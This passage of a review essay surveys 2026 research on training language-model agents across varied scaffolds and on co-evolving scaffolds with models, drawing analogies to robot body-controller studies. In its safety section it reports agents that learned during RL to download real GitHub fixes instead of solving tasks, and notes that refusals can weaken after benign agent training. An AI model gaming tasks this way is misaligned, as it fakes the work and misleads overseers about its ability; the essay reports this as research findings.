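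*OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports large gains from training in three scaffolds. In Codex, its base model succeeded on 12.2% of ClawEval tasks. This rose to 16.8% after training in ZeroClaw alone, and to 32.5% after training in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together. The score in ZeroClaw was also slightly higher with three training scaffolds (48.5%) than with one (46.0%). Because Codex was one of the three, these results are evidence for training in the scaffold that people will use, but they don't show how the model would do in a new one.

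The kind of variety could matter more than the number of scaffolds. Bai and colleagues' scaffolds share a common design and differ in separate, recognisable parts, which may help a model learn what each change means, whereas Le and colleagues' four scaffolds differ in everything at once. No study has compared the two kinds of variety with the same model, tasks and budget. The very low success rate and the lack of a single-scaffold version seem enough to explain most of the conflict.

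### Varying the call format alone

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a more direct test of one part of the scaffold, the call format. The model's training data express tool definitions, calls and results in many templates, including JSON, XML, Python-style calls and TypeScript-style interfaces. The Qwen team increased only the number of templates, keeping the amount of data and the training settings fixed. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose, probably because the model could no longer rely on one memorised template.

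The finished model formatted calls correctly 92.7% of the time on average across the formats of five coding tools, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2. GLM-4.7 scored 100% with one tool's format and 0% with another's.

However, correct calls don't guarantee equal success across scaffolds. The team had also trained the model on transcripts from several scaffolds, including SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent and OpenHands. It scored between 70.6% and 71.3% in those three on SWE-bench Verified, but on the multilingual version of the benchmark it scored 64.3% in OpenHands and 56.2% in mini-swe-agent. Training in both scaffolds therefore did not make them interchangeable, although part of the gap comes from the scaffold itself, since Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also did worse in mini-swe-agent, by 3.4 and 6.3 points.

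At an earlier stage of training, the team found that practice in one scaffold helped only a little in others. Training on OpenHands transcripts transferred poorly to SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent transcripts transferred moderately well to OpenHands. The team attributes the difference to OpenHands being more specialised. If that is right, which scaffolds are used in training matters as well as how many.

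### Using other scaffolds only after failure

Training in other scaffolds leaves less time for training in the one the developer cares about most. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this. They used DeepSeek Harness as the original scaffold and had a language model write 19 variants, each meant to repair particular failures. During training, the agent first attempts each task eight times in the original scaffold. If all eight attempts fail, it makes eight more, each in a different variant. A success in a variant gives RL a behavior to reinforce on a task from which the model would otherwise have learned nothing.

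In one case, the agent learned to recover a Venmo account in a variant of the scaffold by reading the emailed codes, resetting the password and checking that it could log in. It later did the same for an Amazon account in the original scaffold. A model trained only in the original scaffold requested the code and opened the inbox but never changed the password.

The table gives average success for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, always tested in the original scaffold. AppWorld tasks involve everyday apps, SWE-Gym tasks involve software repairs, and DBBench tasks involve databases.

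| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 17.5% | 56.9% |
| Original scaffold only | 49.0% | 22.5% | 64.0% |
| The same, with eight more attempts after failure | 51.9% | 23.3% | 64.7% |
| Original and Claude Code in a fixed mix | 46.7% | 23.3% | 62.8% |
| Original and four variants in a fixed mix | 47.8% | 24.4% | 61.9% |
| Variants only after failure | 56.9% | 28.8% | 71.0% |

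In the original scaffold, the fixed mixes lowered scores by one to two points on AppWorld and DBBench and raised them by one to two on SWE-Gym. Introducing variants only after failure did better than either mix on all three benchmarks. Extra practice can't explain the advantage, at least on AppWorld, where this method used 3,032 training attempts, fewer than the 3,616 used by the version with more attempts in the original scaffold.

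The model also gained less from the scaffold variants after training. Before training, choosing the most promising scaffold for each AppWorld task raised success by 13.5 points over the original scaffold. After training, the same kind of choice added 4.6 points.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues then tested the model in Claude Code and OpenClaw, neither of which it had trained in. On AppWorld and SWE-Gym, it beat the other trained versions in both scaffolds, including, in Claude Code, the version trained there. The method produced a better model in every scaffold they tried, but the model still scored lower in these two than in the original.

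### What more variety cannot fix

Some of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with the model. Mu and Shen (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, write an agent's expected result as a difference between two terms:

J(π, h) = C(h) − M(π, h)

C(h) is the ceiling, the best result that any policy can achieve in scaffold h, and M(π, h) is what policy π loses through its own poor decisions in that scaffold. Training changes only M, so a poorly designed scaffold has a low ceiling however many scaffolds the model has practised in. Training on many scaffolds should therefore be judged by how close the model comes to each scaffold's ceiling, not by whether it scores equally in all of them.

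Nobody can observe the ceiling directly, so Mu and Shen used a stronger model as a stand-in for the best possible policy. Subtracting the estimated loss from the estimated ceiling ranked a set of coding scaffolds on Terminal-Bench Lite in the same order as their measured scores, and neither estimate did so alone. The accuracy of the ceiling estimate depends on how closely the stronger model approximates the best possible policy, and that model may also perform better with some scaffolds than others.

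A model can also depend on something that stayed the same throughout its training. Le and colleagues report that Moonshot AI varied scaffold configurations when it trained Kimi K3. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, K3 scores almost the same in its native scaffold, Kimi Code (67.5%), as in mini-swe-agent (67.3%). But when Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product team, announced the model, it warned that K3's output may become "highly unstable" in a scaffold that doesn't pass back all of its earlier reasoning. During training, K3 always had that reasoning in its context. The team recommends using a scaffold known to be compatible, such as Kimi Code, and advises against switching to K3 partway through a session with another model.

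### Safety was not part of these tests

Bai and colleagues, Le and colleagues, the Qwen team and *Harness-S* all measured task success, but none measured whether models still refuse harmful requests or ask for permission after a change of scaffold. Le and colleagues note that a safety test can miss behaviour that depends on tools or feedback the tested scaffold lacks.

A few of their measurements come close to measuring safety. Bai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well agents followed the scaffold's instructions and recovered from errors, and both ratings improved with varied training. But an agent can follow a scaffold's instructions and still carry out a harmful request. In *Harness-S*, the untrained model read its data back after the last change in 69.2% of AppWorld runs. Ordinary RL lowered this to 56.9%, while training with the variants kept it at 69.4%. Reading data back is a useful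 sign of carefulness, but the researchers measured it only in the original scaffold.

During RL, the Qwen team's agents learned to download the real fixes from GitHub instead of solving the tasks. The team blocked any tool call that contained both a repository link and a network command, told the agent why, and found no more cheating when it inspected the runs. It doesn't report whether the trained model cheats in a scaffold without the block.

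Training on varied scaffolds could help safe behaviour generalise as it does skill, but only if the reward covers safe behaviour. Hahm and colleagues found that training on harmless agent tasks can weaken refusals, and adding scaffolds to such training might be as likely to spread that effect as to prevent it. An experiment could test this with Bai and colleagues' 18 training scaffolds and 18 held-out ones, scoring refusals and requests for permission alongside task success.

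For now, developers leave whoever writes the scaffold to set some of the limits on a model's behavior. K3's developers warn that it may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an unclear request. They advise anyone who needs firm limits to write them into the system prompt or AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for agents.

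## How far does the robot evidence carry over to language-model agents?

The robot experiments show why a part fitted to its partner can score badly with a better partner, and the same reasoning applies to a model and its scaffold. The size of the losses doesn't carry over, because a language model can read about its new tools and starts with far more general knowledge than an evolved controller. A few recent systems improve a scaffold and a model together, much as evolution did with bodies and controllers. They show some of the same patterns, but there is usually another plausible explanation.

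### Matching the parts

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, make the comparison explicitly. They call the model the brain and the scaffold the body. By "brain–body mismatch" they mean either a model that can't operate its scaffold well or a scaffold that leaves the model's abilities unused. Spelled out, the comparison has four links:

| Robot studies | Language-model agents | Main difference |
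|---|---|---|
| Body | Scaffold | A scaffold can include instructions for its own use |
| Controller | Model | The model has learned from a huge range of text before it meets the scaffold |
| Changed body | Scaffold swap | The new scaffold is usually a finished product, not a random mutation |
| Relearning | Further training | The model can also adapt by reading, without any change to its weights |

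A robot's body and an agent's scaffold both stand between a decision and its effect. But physics ties a body's form to what it can do, so lengthening a leg changes its mechanics. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, rewrote a tool list in 31 ways without changing what the agent could achieve. A scaffold may also control when the agent plans, what it remembers and when it stops, which a robot's controller would do. *HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, describes the scaffold as the agent's "executive apparatus", which sounds more like part of a brain than a body.

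The analogy between controller and model is even weaker. Cheney and colleagues' first controllers had no sensors and no description of the body, so they couldn't detect that it had changed. A policy trained on many bodies, with an input identifying the one it controls, is closer to a language model. But a language model may not use a description in its prompt. The models that Kim, Choi and colleagues trained for household tasks had the new tool descriptions in their prompts and still called tools that didn't exist. Narrow training can apparently make a language model behave more like an evolved controller.

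*RoboHarness* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent can do by reading. The agent is a language model that controls a robot by writing code. It starts with a description of the robot and can inspect, edit or replace its tools. In one run a tool returned nothing, so the agent read the tool's script, found a bug, fixed it in one line and ran the tool again. An evolved controller can't repair its own body. The language-model agent can't change its hardware either, but it can change much of the software between its decisions and the robot's joints.

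A scaffold swap also differs from a mutation because people design and test scaffolds, often with finished models, whereas mutations are random and so mostly harmful. A model may have adapted to its scaffold during training even if the scaffold did not evolve alongside it. Engineers can also keep working on a scaffold that scores badly at first, while ordinary selection in the robot experiments could not keep improving a design that did. But engineers could also reject a good design too early if they judged a new scaffold only by how well it works with a model trained in the old one.

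Relearning is the closest match in principle, but most people who swap scaffolds can't retrain the model. They can rewrite the instructions instead, which sometimes recovers much of the lost performance, as it did for Qwen3-4B with merged tools.

### Two systems that change both parts

*HarnessX* updates the scaffold and the model in the same round. Its experiment used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and each round went as follows:

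1. The model attempts all the tasks in the current scaffold, and the system records every run.
2. A fixed program scores the runs.
3. The records go into a shared store, which keeps the last four rounds.
4. A stronger language model studies the failures and edits the scaffold. A program rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve.
5. RL updates the small model from the same records. It compares attempts at the same task across different versions of the scaffold.
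6. The new scaffold and the new model begin the next round together.

Changing both the model and the scaffold gave a best score of 41.7% on GAIA and 54.0% on WebShop, compared with 37.4% and 49.0% when only the scaffold changed. Each test had about 100 tasks, the same ones that guided the edits, so gains of four or five points could be chance. The comparison also doesn't test the final model with an earlier scaffold, so it can't show whether the final model and scaffold had become fitted to each other.

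*CoTrace* (2026) uses HarnessX's scaffold components but changes one part at a time. Its agents do technical jobs at a command line:

1. The system groups failed runs by the earliest error from which the agent did not recover.
2. A language model proposes five new scaffolds to deal with these errors. The system tries them on 50 tasks with the model's weights fixed, then tries five more based on the best.
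3. The winner competes with the current scaffold on 102 separate tasks. It normally replaces the current one only if it gains more tasks than it loses.
4. The model trains in the scaffold that won, either with SFT on successful runs or with RL on fresh attempts.
5. The trained model must beat the old model by the same rule, with the scaffold fixed.
6. New tasks replace those that the agent has mastered.

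With SFT, the number of tasks solved rose from 78 to 88 out of 102, with four of the gains from scaffold changes and six from model changes. With RL, it rose from 78 to 90, with five from scaffold changes and seven from model changes. Each experiment was run only once, and repeated tests of the same scaffold and model typically differ by about two tasks.

*CoTrace* also compared two ways of choosing the SFT data. Training on 30 to 50 transcripts per round from the winning scaffold improved the model in two of five attempts. Training on 149 to 308 transcripts pooled from all the candidate scaffolds, including rejected ones, did not improve it in any of three attempts. The mismatch between the pooled transcripts and the winning scaffold is a plausible cause, but the two collections also differed in their prompts, how recent the transcripts were, and the number of transcripts per task.

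### Did CoTrace's models become fitted to their scaffolds?

The cleanest test in *CoTrace* covers one model update and the scaffold change that followed it:

| Tasks solved out of 102 | Original model | Model after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 78 | 82 |
| Next adopted scaffold | 82 | 86 |

Each change adds four tasks whether or not the other has been made, so the interaction is (86 − 82) − (82 − 78) = 0. The long-legged robot, by contrast, improved only when both changes were made together. But each of the four scores can be off by about two tasks, so an interaction of around four can't be ruled out, and the two scaffolds had a lot in common.

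A second test used conditions much further from those of the original runs. *CoTrace* ran three versions of the model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues, first in mini-swe-agent and then in the scaffold that each version's own run had produced. The untrained version's scaffold had evolved while the model's weights stayed fixed.

| Version | Solved in mini-swe-agent | Solved in its own evolved scaffold | Attempts with no patch |
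|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.7% | 37.3% | 108 → 59 |
| SFT | 24.7% | 35.0% | 155 → 64 |
| RL | 36.7% | 41.0% | 84 → 36 |

The SFT version gained 10.3 points from its own evolved scaffold, compared with 2.7 for the untrained version. Most of that difference, which looks like co-adaptation, comes from attempts that ended without a patch. The evolved scaffolds helped because more attempts ended with a submitted patch. The submitted patches were correct less often in the evolved scaffolds (45% to 47%) than in mini-swe-agent (51% to 54%).

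Formatting errors ended 57 of SFT's attempts in mini-swe-agent, compared with 55 before training, so they don't explain why SFT did so badly there. Attempts that ended without a patch for other reasons rose from 53 to 98, and most of these probably ran into mini-swe-agent's limits, such as its cap of 250 steps. Formatting probably explains part of RL's better result. RL's formatting failures fell to 15, and its training had required a written thought followed by exactly one shell command, much as mini-swe-agent does.

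So SFT made the model worse at finishing its work in mini-swe-agent, but most of the damage didn't show in its own evolved scaffold. The model may have come to rely on that scaffold's features, such as reminders that its steps are running out. Or SFT may have made it more likely to get stuck in loops in any scaffold, with the evolved one breaking them. Running the untrained and SFT versions in the evolved scaffold, with and without these features, would help to tell the two explanations apart. The result shows that a trained model can depend on its scaffold for basic procedure, but not that its problem-solving became fitted to that scaffold.

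*CoTrace* also reports that the gains largely disappeared on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the starting scaffold, where the SFT version solved 18.3 of 89 tasks on average and the untrained version solved 18.7. It presents this as further evidence that the gains depend on the pairing. The change of tasks seems a more likely cause, because after its first update the model kept its full gain in the starting scaffold on familiar tasks.

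### Does the search settle on one scaffold early?

In the robot experiments, bodies stopped changing long before controllers did. If language-model agents follow the same pattern, their scaffolds should stop improving while the models continue to learn.

The SFT run in *CoTrace* fits this prediction. It adopted a new scaffold in the second round and rejected the next three candidates, which scored four to six tasks lower. The model still improved again in the fifth round. The RL run doesn't fit, because it was still adopting better scaffolds in its fourth and last round.

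Even in the SFT run, co-adaptation may not be the cause of the stagnation. The search tasks became harder as the agent mastered the easy ones, and late proposals repeated the same few kinds of edit. *HarnessX* found similar stagnation when the model's weights never changed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ALFWorld, most edits between rounds 4 and 7 only reworded prompts, and each round gained less than one point. The model could not have adapted to the scaffold, although the scaffold may have been fitted to the model. A search can evidently stagnate without the kind of co-adaptation that trapped the robots.

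### Does the search undervalue good alternatives?

Su and colleagues' system keeps every earlier scaffold and model version so it can pair old models with new scaffolds. In a ten-round run on database questions, they tested each scaffold with each model version and counted the turns in which the model called a missing tool or broke the required format. On a scale from 0 (best pairing) to 1 (worst), the model from round 3 scored between 0.54 and 1.00 in scaffolds 4 to 9 but 0.02 in the final scaffold, where it also achieved the best task result of the run.

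A system that judged this model by its results in scaffolds 4 to 9 might have discarded it. The example only partly matches the robot experiments, because it concerns an undervalued model, whereas the search in Cheney and colleagues' experiments undervalued bodies. The scale also measures violations of the interface's rules, which don't always lead to failure.

The search may also undervalue scaffolds. In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) alternated training and scaffold search with Qwen3.5-2B. On competition mathematics, scaffold search alone reached only 0.42%, because the model usually ran out of space before giving an answer. That search used 46,080 attempts and raised the share of answers in the required format by 0.6 percentage points. After a short period of training had taught the model to write shorter answers, a search of 4,608 attempts raised that share by 3.5 points. This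 shows that the value of a scaffold change depends on the model, but the training had taught a general skill, so it isn't clear evidence of fit between the model and a particular scaffold.

*CoTrace* tests every new scaffold before the model has trained in it, so it should be biased against changes that take time to learn. None of the scaffolds it adopted added a tool, which fits this bias. But new tools made up about 0% of the 216 proposed changes, so the search had hardly tried them. *CoTrace* did not test for the bias directly, which would mean retraining the model in some of the rejected scaffolds, much as Mertan and Cheney trained new controllers for overlooked bodies.

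### Does time to relearn help?

Kim, Lee and colleagues come closest to testing this. In one version, they trained the model fully in the starting scaffold, then searched for a better scaffold and stopped. In the other, they alternated between shorter periods of training and search, so the model could learn to use each new scaffold.

| Correct answers | Training, then search | Repeated switching |
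|---|---|---|
| Questions answered by searching Wikipedia | 43.0% | 48.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.6% | 24.8% |

Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to long training in the starting scaffold, which fitted the model too closely to a setup that was about to change. This agrees with the robot work, but repeated switching has another advantage because each new search starts with an improved model. Adding a final period of training to the first version would show how much relearning contributes. The researchers also report the best test score from each run, which tends to inflate the results.

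Very short periods caused a different problem. In mathematics, when each period had only two rounds of search, the system adopted a scaffold that had scored well by chance. The model then adapted to that scaffold, and the run became so unstable that the researchers stopped it.

The clearest direct evidence for relearning is still the household experiment by Kim, Choi and colleagues, in which brief retraining closed part of the gap. Neither experiment tests the main idea behind innovation protection, which is to keep a lower-scoring new scaffold long enough for the model to learn it. *CoTrace* and *WHALE* both choose between scaffolds before the model has learned them. So does *HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026), which keeps several scaffold-model pairs but trains a model only for the scaffolds that survive selection. *Co-Harness* (2026) also holds the model fixed while it improves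 the scaffold, although it notes that changing the model's weights alters which scaffold edits are meaningful.

### Safety

The robot studies measure distance, reward and task success. None tests whether a controller refuses a harmful command or asks before a risky action, so they don't show whether changing the scaffold makes a language model less safe.

Systems that change both the scaffold and the model add only a little evidence. Su and colleagues' database agent had to refuse requests for data that the user's role did not allow. Its access violation rate was 1.57%, compared with 5.72% for the original model, so improving the scaffold and model together can make an agent obey a rule more often when the score rewards obeying it. They measured this with the final model in its final scaffold, and did not test whether the model would still obey the rule in a scaffold built by someone else.
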